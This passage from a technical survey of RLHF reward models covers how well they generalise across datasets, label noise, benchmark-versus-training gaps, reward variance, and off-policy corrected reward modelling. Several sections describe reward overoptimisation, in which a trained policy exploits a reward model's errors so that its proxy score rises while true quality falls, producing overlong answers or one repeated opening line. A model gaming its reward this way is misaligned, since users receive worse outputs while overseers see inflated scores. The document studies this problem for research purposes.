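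Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set, the separate reward models scored 76.6% on the dataset they were trained on and 66.3% on the other datasets. The implicit rewards scored 76.7% and 63.5%. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training dataset would have seen almost no difference between the two methods. The result fits Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging responses is simpler to learn than writing them.

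The losses also depended heavily on which dataset the model was trained on and which it was tested on. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 74.4% of Arena votes, about the same as the 74.1% for one trained on Arena itself. But the Arena-trained model scored 66.2% on UltraFeedback, compared with 77.7% for the UltraFeedback-trained model. This may be because UltraFeedback is much larger and has more varied prompts. Both models did much worse on HH-RLHF than a model trained on it, which scored 70.4%. The UltraFeedback-trained model scored 58.0% and the Arena-trained model 54.2%.

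Lin and colleagues then tried to change one thing at a time. For a shift in prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, which the same annotators had labelled. For a shift in responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new answers with two Llama 3 models and had GPT-4 label them by the original protocol. The separate reward model did better than the implicit reward in both tests. They also used each one to label a policy's new responses over two rounds of DPO training. The policy trained with the separate reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained with the implicit reward.

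### Moving between datasets of the same kind

HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback differ in purpose as well as in text. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) reduced the difference in purpose by grouping datasets into helpfulness and harmlessness and moving only between datasets in the same group. The helpfulness group contains HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpful part of HH-RLHF, which they call Anthropic Helpful.

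They mainly wanted to know how much a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels. They trained a small reward model on half of each dataset and used it to label the other half. They then trained a larger model on these weak labels and, for comparison, a second copy of it on the dataset's original labels. The table gives pairwise accuracy for Llama models, using a weak model with 1 billion parameters and a strong one with 8 billion.

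| Training set | Labels | On HelpSteer3 | On Anthropic Helpful | On UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Original | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | Weak | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Original | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Weak | 68.9 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Original | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Weak | 70.3 | 62.7 | 76.7 |

With original labels, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on its own test set. But Anthropic Helpful is hard for every model, and even the one trained on it reaches only 72.6%. Comparing models on the same test set is fairer. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 11.7 points lower than the model trained on Anthropic Helpful.

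Measured this way, with original labels throughout, accuracy fell by an average of 5.2 points across all the moves. The average drop, calculated from the individual accuracies for both Llama and Qwen models, was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points).

The harmlessness average is low partly because some models scored higher on a dataset they weren't trained on than the model that was trained on it. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. A model trained on RAIL, a much smaller dataset labelled by responsible-AI criteria, scored 96.5%, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. The reason is not clear, but PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels may be noisier or less consistent than its test labels.

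When the test set came from a different dataset, using weak labels instead of the original ones lowered accuracy by another 1.15 points on average. This extra loss was concentrated in a few cases, such as the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, which lost 6.6 points on Anthropic Helpful and 4.8 on UltraFeedback. In other cases, weak labels gave slightly higher accuracy. So most of the average loss came from the change of dataset, and better labels on the old pairs would not have removed it.

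A further test suggests that these losses matter when a reward model selects responses. Llama reward models trained on weak labels chose the best of four UltraFeedback responses. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked correctly 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the one trained on HelpSteer3. This 8.4-point gap was slightly larger than the 6.8-point gap in their pairwise accuracy.

### Representation anchoring and its limits

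Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset makes a model's internal representations too specific to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. Both copies read each training response, and the loss gains a term for the distance between their internal states:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two copies' internal states.

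The method measures the difference only on the words of the response, at the model's last layer. The weight λ was 0.0001, and stronger anchoring generally lowered accuracy because it limited how much the model could learn the preferences. The method added about 14% to training time in a typical run, and developers can discard the frozen copy after training.

Anchoring cut the average extra loss caused by weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as with the original labels. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself also rose, from 75.7% to 77.6%.

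The same move failed with Qwen, where anchoring lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%, below that of the small model that had supplied the labels. Neither changing the anchoring strength nor anchoring at the middle layers fixed this. Anchoring also lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 2.5 points in the move from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3.

Le and colleagues tested anchoring only on models that learned from weak labels. On average, it recovered most of the accuracy lost by using those labels, but the 5.2-point loss with original labels remained. It is not yet known whether anchoring would reduce that loss for a reward model trained on original labels.

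### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A score of 74% on another dataset could have several causes. The reward model may simply misjudge a quarter of the new responses. Or it may judge them well while the test labels are noisy. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random and the model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e.

If 20% of a test's labels are flipped at random, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 74%, and a perfect one would score only 80%. This noise also shrinks differences between models, so a true loss of ten points would appear as six.

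The same formula applies when every label is correct but follows a different rule. Suppose the old and new labelling rules disagree on 20% of the test pairs, and the reward model follows the old rule 90% of the time, whether or not the rules agree. It again scores 74% when judged by the new rule. This is a real problem for a developer who wants the new rule, but labelling more responses under the old rule would not solve it. Measured accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

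Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in all these respects at once. The preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The three helpfulness datasets also use different labelling methods. The 8.4-point loss on helpfulness is therefore an upper estimate of the error that unfamiliar text alone causes, unless noise is high, in which case the true error could be larger.

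One solution is to label everything by a single rule. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, used a gold reward model for all their training and test labels. They tested ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on new prompts, first with responses from the same language models as in training and then with responses from other models. For one reward model, Kendall's τ was 0.705 in the first test and 0.587 in the second. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs that the reward model and the gold model order the same way minus the share they order differently, so, ignoring ties, agreement fell from about 85% to 79%. Because the same gold model labeled both tests, the six-point drop is a real increase in error relative to that model.

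Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained simple reward models separately on four datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each, and tested them on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Accuracy was 82.2% for the model trained on UltraFeedback, 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. Because the test pairs were relabelled, noise in the original UltraFeedback labels cannot explain these gaps, but conflicting labelling rules still could, since each training set kept its own labels.

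Pukdee and colleagues link part of the difference to what they call connectivity. Connectivity is low when two reward functions could score the training pairs almost identically and still disagree on the test responses. Although SHP's responses are Reddit comments, its connectivity to the UltraFeedback test set was more than four times that of HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback's training data had lower connectivity to that test set than SHP did, but it produced larger score gaps between responses, which make the responses harder to rank in the wrong order.

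Fully separating the effects of unfamiliar text, conflicting labelling rules and annotation noise would require old and new responses, each labelled under both the old and the new rule. Testing a reward model on new responses under the old rule would show how much accuracy it loses on unfamiliar text. Switching the same responses to the new rule would show the effect of the conflict, and having annotators label some pairs twice would give an estimate of noise. The GPT-4 experiment by Lin and colleagues comes close to the first of these comparisons. *reWordBench* (2025) instead rewrites test inputs without changing their meaning or the correct ranking. Leading reward models did substantially worse on the rewritten inputs.

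### Test pairs from the training collection

Developers often test a reward model on randomly chosen pairs held back from its training collection. These pairs come from the same response models, labelling rules and filters as the training pairs. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a standard reward model trained on the Skywork 80K set scored 92.6% on held-back Skywork pairs, 71.7% on UltraFeedback and 61.9% on HH-RLHF.

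Much of that drop reflects how easy the Skywork pairs are. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.6% on them, slightly higher than on its own test set. A model trained on HH-RLHF scored only 72.2% on HH-RLHF, so about 10 of the 31 points between Skywork and HH-RLHF come from training on a different dataset.

Holding back a whole source is a stricter test. A team with ten datasets can train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this with a different dataset left out. But the held-out dataset still contains responses from models other than the policy being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during policy training the reward model scores only the policy's own outputs on the training prompts, so accuracy on a benchmark with different prompts or responses can be misleading.

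The direct way to measure the loss is to sample pairs of responses from the policy and have people label them under the intended rule. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about plus or minus four points at 95% confidence. That is enough to detect a ten-point loss, but detecting a loss of two or three points would require several thousand pairs.

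## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward model

Pairwise accuracy is an average over all the pairs in a test, but training and best-of-N selection both favour responses with high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Optimisation makes both kinds of response more common, so the reward model's errors are usually worse on the policy's final responses than on average.

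### Why high scores are overestimates

Suppose a reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error each follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If it picks the best of 16 responses, the winner's average score is about 2.5, but its average true quality is only about 1.25. With 1,000 responses, those averages are about 4.6 and 2.3.

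Gao and colleagues give the general rule. When both averages are zero,

expected true quality = score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error)),

where V is the variance across responses. Selection still helps under this rule, since true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly.

In their experiments, however, true quality eventually fell. They mainly blame responses unlike the training data, for which the score tracks quality less closely. In the earlier length example, the linear reward model's score keeps rising as training pushes a policy towards longer answers, while true quality rises up to 300 words and then falls. Gao and colleagues had seen real cases of this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

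### The curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of different sizes and tracked its gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score follows

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

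reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

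With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. With 16 samples, the gain is already 0.99. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the best gain from 1.4 to 1.8.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could move further before quality fell. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with model size. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times gave no improvement.

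Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The two methods look more alike when their results are plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

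The experiments also tested the KL penalty, on which theoretical results were divided. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as with no penalty. In this setup, a developer could have got the same result by ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may depend heavily on training settings.

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline in win rate.

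These curves describe a favourable case for a reward model, because every comparison in Gao and colleagues' training data came from the initial policy, however large the dataset. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size, but those held-out pairs came from the initial policy too. The pairs in a merged collection don't match the policy's outputs even at the start of training.

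### Benchmark scores and best-of-16 selection

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict a reward model's usefulness. They had a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project write 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding, factual questions and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. The reward models' average results on these tasks correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions were the best single predictor, and scores on its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

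The choice of policy affects this result. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but more of the 16 answers from those models were correct, so the reward models had less to choose between. The 113 reward models also covered a wide range of benchmark scores. A strong correlation over such a range shows that the benchmark separates good reward models from poor ones, but its ranking of the good ones can be much less reliable.

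In a narrower test, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared six reward models on answers that followed or ignored a particular user's wishes. Accuracy on this benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results from best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with results from PPO. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were 0.14 or lower. With only six models, correlations of this size often arise by chance, and the paper gives confidence intervals for each model's accuracy but not for the correlations.

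### Seventeen reward models in PPO

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO, on prompts from the Tulu 3 preference mixture. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data averaged 60.3. The table groups the reward models by starting model and training data. Its last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so their numbers are not comparable.

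| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (nine models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (three models) | Tulu with flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B (two models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three models) | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

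The nine reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them performed about equally well. The best policy scored 60.7, and its reward model scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Benchmark scores did identify the very bad reward models, one of which lowered the policy's average to 38.0. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) from each run, so the table does not show any decline later in training.

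The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but the policies trained against them barely improved on the starting point. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training, so sharing a pretrained model was not enough to make these reward models work well for policy training. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

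The preference data cannot explain all of this difference. One Llama-based reward model and two Tulu-based ones were trained on the same Tulu pairs with the same settings. After PPO, the policy scored 56.4 with the Llama-based model and 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tulu-based ones. In best-of-16, the Llama-based model was slightly ahead, at 54.7 against 53.6 and 53.0. A developer who gets poor results from a downloaded reward model should therefore not assume that its old preference pairs caused them. Malik and colleagues recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one for the policy at hand, instead of downloading the finished model.

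One possible cause of the poor PPO results is a reward model's bias towards the style of the model it was built from. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than other reward models did, and Llama- and Qwen-based ones likewise favoured answers from their own model families. The bias remained among reward models trained on the same preference data, although training on Tulu pairs also made reward models favour Tulu's answers. Nobody has tested whether this bias caused the poor results.

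If it did, that would help explain why best-of-16 was not affected. A Llama-based reward model may reliably pick the correct answer from 16 written by Tulu and still slightly overrate answers phrased the way Llama would phrase them. Best-of-16 doesn't change the policy, so it can make a phrase at most 16 times as common. PPO repeatedly samples from the updated policy and rewards the same phrasing, so a small bias can build up over many updates.

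The two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs also produced worse policies than those in the first row. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the reward models' training prompts and the PPO prompts, but the Skywork set is also less than a third the size of the Tulu mixture, which includes responses from the Tulu policy itself. These two reward models were mediocre in best-of-16 as well, so best-of-N does not protect against every kind of mismatch.

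Developers at Alibaba had run into the same problem earlier. They wrote in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks did not necessarily lead to a better policy after reinforcement learning. Their own reward model's training data closely matched its policies, because they used the same prompts as in reinforcement learning and responses from Qwen models at several stages of training.

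### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank a policy's responses perfectly and still be a poor guide for training if it gives them all nearly the same score. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average, so each update is tiny when every score is close to that average.

In this example, a policy gives answers A, B and C one-third of the time each. Their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the policy's average true quality starts at 0.5. The table shows two reward models' scores for these answers, and the policy's average true quality after one simple update against each model, using the same step size.

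| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | True quality after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.502 |
| Less accurate | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 0.547 |

The less accurate reward model ranks C above B, but its first update improves the policy about 20 times as much as the accurate model's does. It works well here because it still ranks the best answer first. If it had given C the highest score, the same large updates would have made the policy worse. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the accurate reward model would do at least as well there, however close together its scores were.

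*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when reward variance is low. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to this variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model may clearly separate one policy's responses but barely separate another's.

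Multiplying every score by ten increases the variance of the rewards, but it also magnifies the noise in updates based on a limited number of samples. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results. How best to train reward models that produce higher variance is still an open question.

The paper's main experiment is directly relevant to reused data. The researchers trained five reward models for a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The training pairs came from the policy for some prompts and from UltraFeedback for the rest. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs. The table shows variances after the researchers put all the scores on a common scale.

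| Prompts with pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained only on old responses did best on UltraFeedback and worst on the policy's own responses. Its scores for the policy's responses also varied least, with half the variance of scores from the model trained entirely on the policy's pairs. Policies trained against reward models that were accurate on old responses but inaccurate on new ones learned poorly and tended to overoptimise.

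The researchers also tested the gold reward model and a flattened copy of it, which ranked responses in the same order but gave rewards with a variance of only 0.11. Policies trained with the flattened copy improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with one of the learned reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score directly. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

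After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score, while accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs correlated at −0.51. The second correlation was negative partly because the experiment included the flattened copy, a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. High variance alone is not enough to produce a large gain in gold score. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but the gold scores did not rise to match.

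Developers can estimate reward variance without new labels by sampling several responses to each prompt and scoring them. The Qwen2.5 developers ordered their training prompts by this variance, from highest to lowest.

### Reasoning judges and short-answer judges

The reward models so far in this section were scalar. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reported a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness for judges that write a verdict. Their task was creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

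They began with pairs of human-written stories from Reddit and treated the story with more votes in each pair as the preferred one. They trained a gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge then labelled about 22,000 story pairs, which they used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size when tested on human-written stories.

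The judges then compared stories written by the policies in training. For each prompt, a policy wrote two stories, a judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the verdict by DPO. The researchers dropped pairs with no clear winner. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts to Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

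Short-answer judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings where judge and policy were matched in size, all except the one with the smallest policy (0.6 billion parameters). Their average lead in peak rating was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons. This uncertainty does not include variation between training runs, because each setting had only one run per type of judge.

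A separate comparison used policies with 4 billion parameters, trained by judges of the same size. The policy's gold rating peaked at 961 with the short-answer judge. With the reasoning judge, it peaked at 803 after 320 steps and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same 140 steps, the reasoning judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972. This is typical overoptimisation, although the size of the fall is uncertain because the gold rating was still 577 ten steps before the end.

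Larger policies peaked earlier when trained against a reasoning judge. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, and the one with 4 billion around step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect, but they measured progress by KL divergence instead of training steps. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

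Raychev and colleagues caution that the comparison cannot show that reasoning itself caused the harm, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. Short-answer judges learned directly from the labels, while reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final verdict. One hypothesis is that the reasoning judges learned arguments that lead to the right verdict on Reddit stories but are unreliable on other text.

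The gold judge is a further weakness because it is itself a short-answer Qwen3 model and may share preferences with the short-answer judges. No human readers rated the policies' stories. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings and preferred the short-answer judge's policy in 42, about half. A high gold rating also did not mean that the policy wrote varied stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the short-answer judge's best policy began with the same line.

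The same study compared checkpoints of one reasoning judge. One that was 79.2% accurate on human-written stories trained a better policy than a later one that was 82.3% accurate. The researchers offer a possible explanation from the mathematics of DPO. How much reversing a pair's label changes the update, and in what direction, depends on the two responses, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in very different directions.

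Suppose two judges each get one pair in ten wrong. The first judge's mistakes are unrelated to each other, so many of the wrong updates cancel out. The second always errs in favour of the same opening line, so its wrong updates add up. The policy then uses that line more often, which gives the judge more chances to reward it. Raychev and colleagues could not check whether this happened in their experiments because they lacked data on individual pairs.

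## Correcting for the shift without new labels

A reward model can be accurate on the responses it currently has to score even if it can't be accurate on all responses. Ackermann and colleagues use this idea in off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). As the policy changes, they refit the reward model to the same old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. Other methods adapt the reward model using unlabelled responses from the policy, which are easy to generate. Ensembles and stronger KL penalties are meant to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, but they don't correct those errors.

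### Importance weights for preference pairs

Pollsters who reach too few young people count each young respondent more than once. Importance weighting applies the same correction to a training loss:

average loss on new pairs = average of w × loss on old pairs,

where the importance weight w is a pair's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If the prompts and the labelling rule stay the same, the factors for the prompt and the label cancel, which leaves

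w = (π(A | x) / μ(A | x)) × (π(B | x) / μ(B | x)),

where π is the current policy and μ is the model that wrote the old responses. If the policy is six times as likely as the old model to give response A and half as likely to give response B, the pair counts three times. A developer can compute both ratios by running the two language models over the stored text.

The weighted fit approaches the best parameters for the current policy's responses as the number of pairs grows, but with limited data it can be much noisier than the ordinary fit. Ackermann and colleagues' upper bound on the weighted fit's extra loss is proportional to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest weight doubles, it typically takes four times as many pairs to keep the bound the same.

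### What large weights cost

Suppose 2% of the old pairs compare two bulleted answers, but the policy has changed and 80% of new pairs would. Each bulleted pair then gets a weight of 80/2 = 40, and every other pair gets 20/98, or about 0.2. In a collection of 10,000 pairs, only 200 are bulleted, but they carry 80% of the total weight. One wrong label among them does as much damage as almost 200 wrong labels among the rest.

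The effective sample size measures this loss of information. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from outdated samples, defines it as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If all 10,000 weights are equal, the effective sample size is 10,000. In the example it is about 312, so the weighted fit is roughly as noisy as a fit to 312 pairs from the new distribution. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than 2,000 pairs, and reaching an effective sample size of 2,000 would take about 64,000 old pairs.

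Real weights vary more than this, because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a whole response. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effective sample size while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It fell below half the batch at step 11, when tokens from the older model had become about 14% less likely on (geometric) average under the current policy. A formula that assumes normally distributed log ratios had predicted that the weights would stay usable for longer. Those weights were for single tokens, whereas the weight for a pair of 50-token summaries is the product of 100 such ratios.

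Practitioners therefore usually shrink importance weights, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. Ackermann and colleagues combine two ways of doing so:

w = (P_new / (α × P_old + (1 − α) × P_new))^η,

where P_new and P_old are the pair's probabilities under the new and old distributions. They set α to 0.9 and η to 0.001 in all their main language-model experiments. However likely a pair has become, the fraction inside the brackets cannot exceed 10, and 10 to the power of 0.001 is about 1.002. A pair that has become a million times less likely still gets a weight of 0.986. The table applies different amounts of shrinking to the bulleted pairs.

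| Weights | Each bulleted pair | Each other pair | Bulleted share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | 40 | 0.20 | 80% | 312 |
| Square root of the full weights | 6.3 | 0.45 | 22% | 3,240 |
| OCRM's settings | 1.002 | 0.998 | 2.01% | 10,000 |

OCRM's settings avoid the noise, but they also leave the mixture of pairs almost exactly as it was.

### The retraining loop and its results

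In principle, the reward model needs refitting after every policy update. That would be far too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it at intervals. They first have the supervised fine-tuned model generate about 278,000 pairs of responses, which a gold reward model labels. They train a reward model on these pairs with equal weights and use it for PPO until the policy has generated 100,000 responses.

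They then compute how likely the current policy and the original model are to give each stored response, turn these probabilities into weights, and use the weights to retrain the reward model on the old labels. PPO continues against the new reward model for another 100,000 responses, and then the cycle can repeat. At each switch they reset PPO's value function, because it had learned to predict the old reward. Switching more often gave worse results, possibly because a new value function is inaccurate for roughly its first 20,000 responses.

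They also change the reference point of the KL penalty. In each new stage, the penalty measures the distance from the policy at the start of that stage instead of from the original fine-tuned model. They reason that the retrained reward model should be most accurate near that starting policy, so the policy should stay close to it during training.

The table shows how often the gold reward model scored a policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response. For the largest Pythia model, the researchers replaced PPO with GRPO, a related algorithm that needs no value function.

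| Policy and task | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

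OCRM improved on the standard method in every setting, though by only three or four points on chat. The 28-point gain for the 2.8-billion-parameter model is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since PPO did worse with it than with the smaller Pythia model. Only the first row averages several runs (three), with a standard deviation of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM.

The gain also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model for both labelling and evaluation, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for three-stage training. Three-stage training took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, not much longer than the 549 minutes for PPO, because retraining a reward model takes much less time than generating responses.

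### Where the gain comes from

OCRM changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately, in single runs on the summarisation task with Pythia 1B.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points that separate PPO from three-stage OCRM. Two-stage OCRM did 1.1 points better than moving the reference alone, which is well within the variation between runs. Three-stage OCRM's 4.2-point lead is more likely to be real. In a longer run, the win rate reached 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five.

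It is doubtful that the weights explain the rest. With every weight so close to 1, the retrained reward model learns from nearly the same mixture of pairs as the first. The results also show no clear trend as the weights get stronger. In another set of two-stage runs, the win rate was 74.3% with η at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. (These runs used α = 1, which removes the cap.)

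Another explanation is that any newly trained reward model would have helped. Two reward models trained on the same pairs differ somewhat by chance, so switching between them could stop the policy from exploiting mistakes that only the first one makes. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would test this, but no published ablation does so. The best evidence for the weights is still the small simulation with points on a square, where the reward model's accuracy recovered with the weights at full strength.

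Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty, because the penalty no longer counts the distance the policy moved in earlier stages. Lowering β alone also improved PPO, though not to the level of OCRM. ProRL, a project from the same period, uses the moved reference on its own, under the name "reference resets". Moving the reference requires no information about the old responses, so a developer with a merged collection could adopt it directly.

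### Old responses of unknown origin

Computing the weights requires the probability of every old response under the model that wrote it, which Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. Merged collections rarely record which model that was, and a developer who knows its name still needs its parameters, prompt format and sampling temperature. Anthropic never released the early Claude model behind HH-RLHF, and the Reddit comments in SHP were not written by a model.

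Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), a variant of DPO, avoids the problem by weighting each response only by its probability under the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues show that this weighting is correct only if the old model gave every response the same probability, which no useful language model does. They concede that it may be a reasonable fallback when the old model is unknown. WPO beat DPO in three of their six settings and lost to it in the others.

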